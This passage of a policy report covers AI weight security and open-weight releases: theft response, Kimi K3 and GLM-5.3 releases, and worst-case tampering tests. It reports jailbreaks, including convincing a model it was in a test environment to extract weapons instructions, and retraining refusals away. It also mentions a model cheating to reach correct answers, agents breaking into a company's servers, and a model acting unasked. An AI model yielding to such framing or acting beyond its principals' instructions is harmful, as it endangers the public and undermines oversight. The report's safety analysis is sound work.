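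If the estimates are right, these companies can probably hold off criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Anthropic replied that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to work together. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic's answer fits RAND's view of Level 5, though it shifts part of the job to the government. But RAND thinks a company can reach Level 3 within months.

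The US government has no settled standard for protecting weights. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended that defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres agree on guidelines and test them in a government facility. Someone would then have to enforce the guidelines, and another RAND report looks for precedents in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, where regimes already make companies follow security standards.

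### When the weights are on another company's servers

Developers often keep weights on computers that belong to someone else. In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside the company and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. Even with this limited distribution, both companies must protect the weights, because a thief could steal them from either one.

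The cloud provider and the developer divide the work of securing the weights roughly by what each controls. The cloud provider locks and guards the building, checks it for intruders and hidden devices, vets its staff and maintains the machines. The developer decides which providers may hold the weights and which of its employees may use them, and it writes the software that loads them. Each company monitors its own accounts and systems, so an investigation would probably need records from both.

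Under RAND's Level 3, a developer's supply chain should be as secure as the developer itself, so the developer is responsible for choosing a good provider and checking on it. The developer depends on the provider even more at Level 4, because some measures may require changes to how the data centre is built, which a developer that rents space cannot make alone.

A contract can set out all of these duties, including how quickly each side must tell the other about a break-in. But Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract once the weights leave its own data centre. The problem is growing because more customers want to run valuable models on infrastructure they control.

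The standard is the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026. Suppose a developer lets a bank run its model on the bank's own servers. The weights arrive encrypted. When the bank starts the model, its server requests a single-use challenge from a separate service called a key broker. The server's chips then produce a signed report that ties the challenge to the exact software running on them. The broker checks the signatures and releases the decryption key only if everything matches the developer's conditions. The key is locked to that one protected session. If the bank later breaks the conditions, the developer can have the key withheld.

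This would give developers back some of the control they lose when weights leave their servers. A thief who took the encrypted file without the key could not run it. The scheme has serious limits, though. OPAQUE says it has tested the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Nobody can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from a chip, and researchers have documented physical attacks of this kind. Withholding the key also would not stop someone from using a decrypted copy they had already taken.

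### What developers promise and who answers for it

Most large developers have published a safety policy that covers weight security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the testing organisation METR, compared twelve safety policies and found that all except the one from Naver, a South Korean company, included measures to protect weights. Companies usually promise to protect a model's weights against more sophisticated thieves as the model becomes more dangerous. Eight of the policies also set conditions for halting development if a model becomes dangerous before the company has suitable protections. This matters for theft because someone can steal a model's weights well before its release.

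OpenAI's policy requires the company to have appropriate security controls in place during development once a model reaches the "High" threshold, meaning that it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI has a good deal of discretion over which controls count as "appropriate". A promise to reach a particular RAND security level would be easier to check.

All twelve policies address accountability, which METR defines as plans for internal and external oversight of how well the company carries out its policy. At OpenAI, for example, an internal safety group reviews and approves the company's account of how each kind of severe harm might occur. This makes someone responsible for checking the policy, but it does not settle who could delay a profitable launch because the servers were not secure enough. RAND addresses this at Level 4, which calls for a security team that other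 parts of the company cannot pressure into compromises and for management that puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. A company at Level 3 may not have given its security team the power to resist such pressure.

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect proprietary and unreleased weights. Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two researchers separately answered each one for every company. The two agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved their disagreements.

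Three of the criteria concerned weights: whether the company stored them in a suitably secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. The companies did worse on this commitment than on any other. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three criteria, and Amazon and Google each met one.

The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in its summary and 23% in its results, and both are poor. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The summary counts Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives the 17% average. The detailed table credits it with all three criteria, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

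However, this result measures disclosure, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had chosen to publish. A company may have good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Some of the zeros also matter less than others. Several of the signatories do little model development, and Meta had already published the weights of its flagship model at the time, so guarding copies of them would have served no purpose. But each criterion was achievable for at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without helping an attacker. If a company publicly commits to protecting its weights but publishes nothing about how it does so, the public has to trust that it is keeping the commitment.

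### The first days after a theft

RAND's 2024 report calls planning for the aftermath of a theft important but does not cover it. No frontier developer has publicly had to carry out such a plan, so the following case is hypothetical. On a Monday morning, a security team finds that several terabytes of data left a rented cloud server over the weekend, and that the server held the weights of the developer's best model.

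The developer and the cloud provider first have to find out what was taken and block the route used to take it. They would compare logs, cancel passwords and keys, disconnect the server and look for other copies that the intruder might still reach. If the stolen file was encrypted and the keys were safe, the thief may be unable to use it. Otherwise, running the model takes only enough computing power and a description of the model's structure, which the weights may reveal. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. By comparison, GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train.

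**Reporting to the authorities** is the duty the developer can carry out most fully, and it should report before it is certain of the details. Some US state laws and the European Union's rules set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The developer also has a practical reason to hurry, because intelligence agencies may know things it does not, such as who else the same hackers have attacked. The cloud provider may well discover the theft first. Its contract with the developer may then determine whether it tells only the developer or the government as well, unless a law already covers this.

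**Warning users** may not reach the people most at risk. A bank that uses the developer's chatbot can keep using it safely, at least for now. But if the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the people who maintain widely used software and those who run hospitals or power grids need a warning. The developer can reach some of them directly and others through the government. It could also give them access to its own copy of the model, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, so that they can find their flaws before the thief does. An early public announcement might help others prepare, but the thief would also learn that the developer knew about the theft.

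**Withdrawing access** depends on what the thief does with the weights. If they appear on a public site, the developer can ask for their removal, as Meta did. A foreign intelligence service would keep its copy private, and nobody can withdraw a private copy. The developer could take its own service offline, but that would hurt its customers and leave the thief's copy running.

Nobody can **repair the safeguards** on the stolen copy either. The developer still has to repair those on its own service, because the thief can practise attacks on a private copy, unmonitored and without a time limit, and then try the successful ones on the version that customers use. The developer would have to assume that its trained-in refusals had become easier to defeat and rely more on classifiers, if the thief had not taken those too.

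**Receiving flaw reports** continues much as it did before the weights were exposed. Researchers may report new jailbreaks, and others may report recognising the stolen model on a website or in a criminal's toolkit.

**Watching for misuse** suffers most when weights are stolen. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported their accounts. Nobody could do the same for a private copy of a stolen model. A cloud company might notice an unfamiliar customer renting many chips, and security companies might notice a new style of attack, but neither would necessarily connect what it saw to the theft.

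In the weeks that follow, governments could try to make the model harder to use, for example by restricting the supply of advanced chips. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) finds that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but may not contain it permanently. Sytsma argues that the long-run task is less to control models than to control the things that let people cause harm with them. For a stolen model that helps with hacking, this would mean fixing the software it could attack. For one that helps with biological weapons, it would mean checking who buys the necessary materials and equipment. Most of this work is the responsibility of people who had no part in guarding the weights.

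## What Moonshot could still do after publishing the weights of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company based in Beijing, deliberately gave up control of Kimi K3, whereas Meta lost control of LLaMA through a leak. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 as a service on its own site and apps, promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and published them on 27 July. For those eleven days K3 was a closed-weight model, and Moonshot could carry out all six duties, much as Anthropic could with Fable 5. It also had time to arrange for others to take over the duties it would soon be unable to carry out.

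### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), more than any previous open-weight model. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI ranks the model behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of the others it tested.

*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more AI chips. Hardly anyone can do that at home, so most people will probably use K3 through Moonshot or another cloud host. On the day the weights came out, seven companies were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

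Moonshot AI wrote a new licence for K3. Anyone may use, alter, sell and redistribute the model if they obey the law and pass on the copyright notice. Large businesses face two further conditions. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use. Moonshot supplies everything "as is" and accepts no liability.

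None of these conditions concerns safety. A host does not have to run a filter, report incidents or install a newer version, and Moonshot kept no right to recall the weights. Moonshot could have attached safety conditions, since it attached others to protect its income and its name. The separate agreements, which US companies are signing according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, might still contain safety conditions. These agreements are probably Moonshot's best means of controlling copies it does not run.

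Moonshot's public documents contain little about safeguards. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, covers architecture, benchmark scores and deployment but has no section on safety. The launch post lists three limitations. The closest to a safety warning is "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear. Moonshot advises developers to restrict the model with explicit instructions, which alerts deployers to the problem but leaves the safeguard to them.

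A developer might keep safeguards light because refusals can lower a model's benchmark scores, and Moonshot was selling K3 partly on its scores. One of Moonshot's coding benchmarks includes security tasks, and a footnote in the model card records how often rival models' safeguards interfered. Out of 80 tasks, Fable 5 passed 13 to a weaker model and refused one, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. Moonshot gives no figure for K3.

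### What outside testers found

Four days before the weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US testing body, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reports two main tests of K3's hacking ability.

In the first test, models had to develop working attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

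The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was built with a way through, so the result supports only the claim that K3, given a foothold, can attack small and poorly defended systems without human help.

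The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks. This weakness existed before Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot could have delayed the release to fix it, but kept to its schedule. The two agencies could do little more than publish their findings, because Moonshot is a Chinese company and the US federal review exempts open weights.

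Publishing the weights did make some further testing easier. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tested a copy of K3 that it ran itself. It found K3 strong on self-contained hacking tasks and particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. Outsiders can rarely test a closed model this way, because the developer controls the machine and can see every request.

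### Which duties Moonshot kept

Moonshot kept the means to carry out all six duties for people who use K3 on its own service. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) prohibits users from breaking the law or attempting jailbreaks, and allows the company to delete their content or close their accounts without notice. Moonshot also runs a filter, which was on when Agarwal (2026) tested the hosted version for *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Moonshot uses these powers.

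In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News reports that Anthropic used what it learned from the banned accounts to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could detect the activity and improve the defences itself because it saw the requests, knew which accounts had sent them and controlled the model. This information comes from Anthropic itself, and nobody outside the company can say how much similar activity it missed.

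If the same people had rented K3 from one of the other hosts, that host could have noticed them and closed their accounts, but they could then have signed up with another host that knew nothing about them. The licence doesn't require hosts to warn one another, or to tell Moonshot or the authorities. If they had run K3 on their own machines, nobody else would have seen their requests. **Watching for misuse** and **reporting to authorities** therefore passed to the hosts for the copies they serve, and lapsed for private copies.

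The task of **repairing safeguards** also passed to whoever runs a copy, but not everyone has done it. Agarwal's audit included the official K3 weights on another company's servers with no filter in front of them, and Moonshot cannot make that company add one.

Moonshot could still **withdraw some access** by taking down its download page, and it may be able to end its agreements with large hosts. The US government could also act against those hosts. Interconnected points out that the Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and that officials could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. A signed contract makes either step easier because it is clearly a business dealing. Neither step would disable private copies of the model.

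Moonshot can **warn users** directly if they have an account or a contract with it. Everyone else, including a bank that runs K3 only for its own staff, can use the model without telling Moonshot who they are. Moonshot can warn them only by posting a public notice, which they may not see.

**Receiving flaw reports** is the duty that publication affects least, because a developer can read and answer reports without controlling every copy of the model. The model card gives a general support address for questions. In September 2026, the security company Mindgard jailbroke an earlier Kimi model, K2.6, by convincing it that it was inside a test environment. The model then gave instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back, and Moonshot did not answer CBS either. One unanswered report does not prove that Moonshot ignores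 them all. Still, a dedicated address and a promise to reply would take very little effort, and Moonshot should provide both even though the weights are public.

Moonshot's terms forbid testing its service for weaknesses without permission, which may also discourage people from reporting flaws they could otherwise find there. Researchers can instead attack a downloaded copy, which the K3 licence allows, but they still need someone at Moonshot to read their findings.

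### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that intends to publish a model can try to keep it from learning dangerous information. Refusals only hide that information, so someone who trains them away can get it back. If the model never learned the information, an attacker has to supply it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They searched the training documents for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to remove. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and attacked them by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after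 the main training. Filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. But when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it.

Moonshot tried filtering on a model roughly 400 times larger, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model in late October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had found hacking material in the text for mid-training, which comes between a model's first broad training and its final tuning, and in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed this material and kept general programming material.

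Moonshot then ran its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Filtering lowered the success rate on hacking tasks from 90.5% to 81%, but the 90.5% is for an unfiltered model that Moonshot never released. The released model's rate was 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. Without filtering, the increase would have been 57.5 points, so filtering prevented about a sixth of it. Filtering also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That may not hinder an attacker much if a failed attempt has few consequences and the model can try again.

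There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect than in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the new model still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its first training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the start. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills than knowledge of biological weapons is. Much of what could help someone make a biological weapon is specialised knowledge found in a small share of documents, but a model that understands code well enough to repair it can often work out how to break it.

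O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtering survived a deliberate attempt to undo it, while Moonshot's scores are for K3.1 Pro as released. Those scores therefore don't show how quickly a modifier could train the missing skills back in. Someone with enough computing power could build hacking exercises like the ones Moonshot removed.

K3's weakness at writing exploits may also have come from missing data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, Anthropic's classifiers would have kept the most dangerous answers out of the training data. If this speculation is right, the safeguards on a closed model also limited the exploit-writing ability of an open model trained on its answers.

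Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim would still allow it to publish a model that matched the most capable hacking models, which are closed and which their developers restrict with classifiers or offer only to vetted users. The open model would have neither protection. The limit also rises whenever anyone releases a stronger model.

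No law appears to have required Moonshot to filter its training data. China proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware about a week before the announcement, but Moonshot must have removed the data earlier, while training the model.

Filtering makes a model less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Filtering a new model also doesn't change the ones already released. K3 is still available, and anyone who switches from it to K3.1 Pro gets a model that is better at hacking.

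### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

Moonshot launched K3 while the US government was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distilling American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the launch prompted much of the US industry to defend open weights. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised an open letter dated 24 July, which 235 companies and organisations had signed by early August, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI held back at first and then signed.

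The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but asked policymakers not to prohibit them. They argued that closed models can also be breached, misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They also argued that open weights let many more people look for flaws and build safeguards, and let defenders use models comparable to their attackers'.

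Two events from 2026 support them. The Fable 5 shutdown took a tool away from defenders within hours. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on Claude models wrongly flagged Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead.

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He proposed keeping powerful chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He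 would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

He mainly disagreed with the letter about who gains from wide access. In biology, he feared that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily bought materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests to settle such questions. He did not rule out safer open weights, and mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as one promising method.

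Critics, including David Sacks at the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic does sell closed models, and cheap open ones compete with them. But the letter's backers also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Microsoft rents out the servers. Amodei's testing proposal would have applied to Anthropic's own models too.

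AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly against precaution and calls for good evidence of harm before any restriction. A closed developer can comply with licensing rules, export controls and liability laws fairly easily because it controls who uses its model and how. An open developer that is held responsible for what strangers do with its weights faces a risk it cannot measure or limit, and may decide not to publish them. Rules that look neutral would then leave everyone renting AI from a few companies. The essay also notes that others can reduce the danger, such as cybersecurity companies that fix flaws and suppliers that control the ingredients for weapons.

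Part of that argument assumed that the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage, which was more plausible in August 2025 than after K3 had completed a simulated network attack on its own. The point about liability is stronger, since Moonshot cannot see how people use private copies of the model.

The two sides are closer on testing than the quarrel suggests. The AI Frontiers essay would accept, if necessary, a duty on frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the results with bodies such as CAISI, and document why they decided to publish. Amodei's post does not address the harder question of what should happen after a bad result. K3 went through a government test of its hacking ability, and the findings about its safeguards were public before the weights were, but nobody had the power to make Moonshot wait. Amodei accepts that testing would have to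 be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

The complaint about unfair burdens is also weaker for duties that do not require control over every copy. After publishing K3's weights, Moonshot could still reply to Mindgard, publish an address for flaw reports, and ask the large hosts that sign its agreements to run filters and report serious incidents.

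## The staged release of GLM-5.3

Moonshot published K3 on schedule even though government testers had just reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Less than three weeks later, another Beijing company, Z.AI, held back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so capable at hacking. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, so Wagner's view was not entirely independent.

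### From announcement to download

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It planned to give a small group of launch partners access first and then widen access, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The company planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the partners worked in security and could use the model only in controlled environments, to evaluate it before others got access. Z.AI appears to have decided on its own to publish the weights, and nothing public suggests that the partners or a government body could have stopped it.

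The weights came out in the last week of August. noze's technical review, *GLM-5.3*, dates the release to 25 August, three days ahead of Z.AI's target. If that is right, the public could download the weights eleven days after the announcement, the same wait as for K3.

Z.AI says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, released in June, and all the improvement comes from later training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anthropic's best model scored 78.0%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of every model Z.AI compared it with.

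Z.AI's surprise at this is a little odd, because Axios reports that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, however, relays Z.AI's account that the ability emerged from longer and more varied software work. Perhaps Z.AI expected the model to get better at finding flaws, but not so much better at exploiting them. Either way, a developer that gives a model security exercises has reason to plan its safety tests before training starts.

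Z.AI said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Of these protections, only the trained refusals are built into the weights, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after publication. OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that their restriction is permanent, while Z.AI's was temporary.

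### What the delay achieved

The best argument for a delay is that a fix made before publication reaches every copy. If a launch partner finds a way past the refusals, the developer can retrain the model before anyone has downloaded it.

The released model still had weak safeguards. The security company Irregular tested the official weights on 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). No open-weight model had done better in Irregular's tests. Z.AI had designed the safeguards to allow authorised security testing, so the model may have complied because the exercises looked legitimate. But an attacker can also make an attack look like a test, and Mindgard had bypassed an earlier Kimi model's safeguards in much this way.

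Anthropic, a competitor, found in September that fairly simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The previous model, GLM-5.2, had a similar weakness. CAISI found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, although it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. Z.AI does not appear to have published what its partners found or what it changed in response, so it may have fixed some serious flaws during the delay that outsiders never saw, but it evidently did not fix the weakness Anthropic found.

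A delay can also give defenders time to fix their software. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software, and many defenders could already have spent months looking for flaws with closed models of similar ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2 matched the performance on narrow hacking tasks of a closed model released four months earlier. The US standards agency NIST estimated a similar lag for GLM-5.3. Z.AI's programme therefore probably helped most where maintainers had no access to the strongest closed models.

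### The framework's four dimensions and three zones

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework for deciding whether and how to release a frontier open-weight model. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge four things together:

- **Deployment environment** covers where people will run the model, for what purpose and under whose supervision. Once the weights are public, this could be a hospital or somebody's spare room.
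- **Threat source** means whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including accidents and faults in the model. Potential attackers range from ordinary users with a published jailbreak to organisations with the staff and computing power of an AI developer.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. For open weights, the relevant measure is what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by training it further.
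- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because companies patch their software quickly or suppliers screen orders for dangerous DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. The risk depends on the environment, the threat sources and the model's capability, and the amount society can absorb depends on its resilience. Tse and colleagues call for a holistic judgement rather than a formula or numerical cut-off. They expect an open model to reach the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer of an open model cannot choose who gets it.

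The judgement puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies that someone has altered to cause harm | Publish the weights with documentation and ordinary safety practices, then monitor the effects through the feedback channels available |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take protective measures | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, restrict the model to approved uses, or offer it as a service while deciding about the weights |
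| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

Suppose a company has trained a coding model and wants to publish it. The model refuses to attack computer networks. The company's security team then trains the refusals away, trains the model on hacking for a week, and finds that it can take over a typical small-business network in six attempts out of ten. The best open model already available succeeds in one attempt out of ten after the same training.

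The relevant capability figure is therefore six in ten, even though the released model would refuse. The model runs on a single rented server, so nobody would supervise most copies. Few people could do the retraining, but one professional team could do it and upload the result for everyone else. Many of the businesses at risk run an old version of a remote-access program and take months to update it. If the model cannot break into well-defended systems and falls short of the company's red line, the company would have good reason to put it in the yellow zone.

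The company withholds the weights and lets the makers of the remote-access program use the model through a monitored service. The makers find and fix the flaws that the model exploits. Three months later, most businesses have installed the update, and the altered model succeeds once in ten attempts, no more often than the model already available. The company could now reasonably move its model to green and publish it. If the update had spread slowly, the model would still be yellow.

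The example works only if something has changed before publication, because monitoring the service protects no one once the weights are public. To move to green, a developer needs evidence that the model has become less dangerous, that its safeguards would survive tampering, or that society has become better prepared, and finishing the planned stages provides no such evidence.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staging in practice, but they do not say which zone it started in or what moved it to the green zone. They also recommend the most intensive treatment, including an outside audit, for open models that exceed the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the best closed models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, so even a developer trying to follow the framework could argue for either more or less testing.

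The score for finding flaws may overstate GLM-5.3's ability. Irregular ran a separate test using flaws it had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs it reviewed, code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to the success. Z.AI restricted internet access during its CyberGym test, but that doesn't prevent a model from using code memorized in training.

### Testing the model without its safeguards

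The retraining in the example is called worst-case testing. Ordinary tests show what a model does for someone who uses it as supplied, so they set a lower limit on the danger. In a worst-case test, the developer acts as a capable attacker would, before real attackers have the weights. The developer trains away the model's refusals, trains it on dangerous tasks, gives it useful tools and measures the result. The developer then compares the altered model with what people can already get elsewhere, because a dangerous ability adds little risk if another free model already has it.

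OpenAI set the precedent with gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on challenges that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieving hidden text.

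The altered model did worse in both areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger threshold. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish.

OpenAI's test was much better evidence than a count of refusals would have been, because OpenAI had its own training methods and plenty of computing power, and few attackers have either. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result could go out of date because attackers can modify the published weights with training methods and tools that nobody had in 2025.

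Z.AI more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in about two months through further training, without changing the base model. The GLM-5.2 weights were already public, so another organisation with similar skills, data and computing power could in principle have done the same. Anyone accurately testing GLM-5.2's worst case in June would have had to predict hacking ability close to the level that led Z.AI to delay GLM-5.3 in August.

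Tse and colleagues now treat worst-case testing as a necessary step before an open release. They want developers to give auditors full access to the weights, repeat the affected tests after any important change to the training, tools or form of release, and try other kinds of tampering, such as merging two models or editing the weights directly. Current safeguards usually fail against at least one kind of tampering. Retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge. Leaving that knowledge out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, has resisted tampering better.

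Z.AI has not yet followed this advice. Its model card for GLM-5.3 gives scores for coding, hacking and office work but none for a copy retrained to do harm. The outside tests did not cover retrained copies either. Irregular used the weights as Z.AI released them, and CAISI's jailbreak tests of GLM-5.2 used only prompts. Irregular met no refusals from the released model, so for hacking, testing a retrained copy would mostly measure how much ability an attacker could add.

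### Responsibility after publication

Until late August, Z.AI was the safeguard owner for GLM-5.3 and could carry out all six duties. It can still do so on its own service. For everyone else's copies, Tse and colleagues suggest indirect ways of **watching for misuse**. A developer can look for patterns of abuse on its own service that people may be repeating on private copies, check altered versions on public sites, and share warnings with other companies. None of these methods would reveal what a particular private user was doing.

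They also want modifiers, hosts and deployers to set up internal safety processes, but they leave open who is responsible when someone alters a published model to cause harm. If a model is found after release to belong in the red zone, they call for a response from the whole ecosystem but name no one to lead it. Hosts, deployers and the developer could each reasonably wait for another to act.

Z.AI kept some influence through its licence. A company that rents out GLM-5.3 to others must pass a Z.AI security review before using it commercially if the company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve months. K3's licence has no comparable condition. Z.AI could use the review to require filters and incident reports from the largest cloud hosts, but it decides what the review covers and might require neither. Smaller hosts and anyone running the model privately are exempt.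 The condition also does not apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version under the standard MIT licence. Flash had 441,348 downloads by 2 September, compared with 94,403 for the full model, according to noze.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, makes recommendations for this stage in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Tse and colleagues cite version 3.0, dated 14 September 2026, though they call it 2.0 in their text. By their account, the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, list forbidden uses, and tell anyone downloading a model about the risks and the security tasks they are taking over. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3, written a few weeks earlier, follows the MIT text almost word for word apart from the security review, and the MIT text prohibits no uses.

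## Copies with the safeguards removed, and the platforms that host them

Z.AI could choose when to publish GLM-5.3 but could not control what other people did with it afterwards. Some people remove a model's refusals and upload the altered copy, which others can use with little technical skill. Altered copies mostly spread through the same websites as the originals, so the operators of those websites are often the last who can act before someone downloads a copy to a private computer.

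### The Financial Times test

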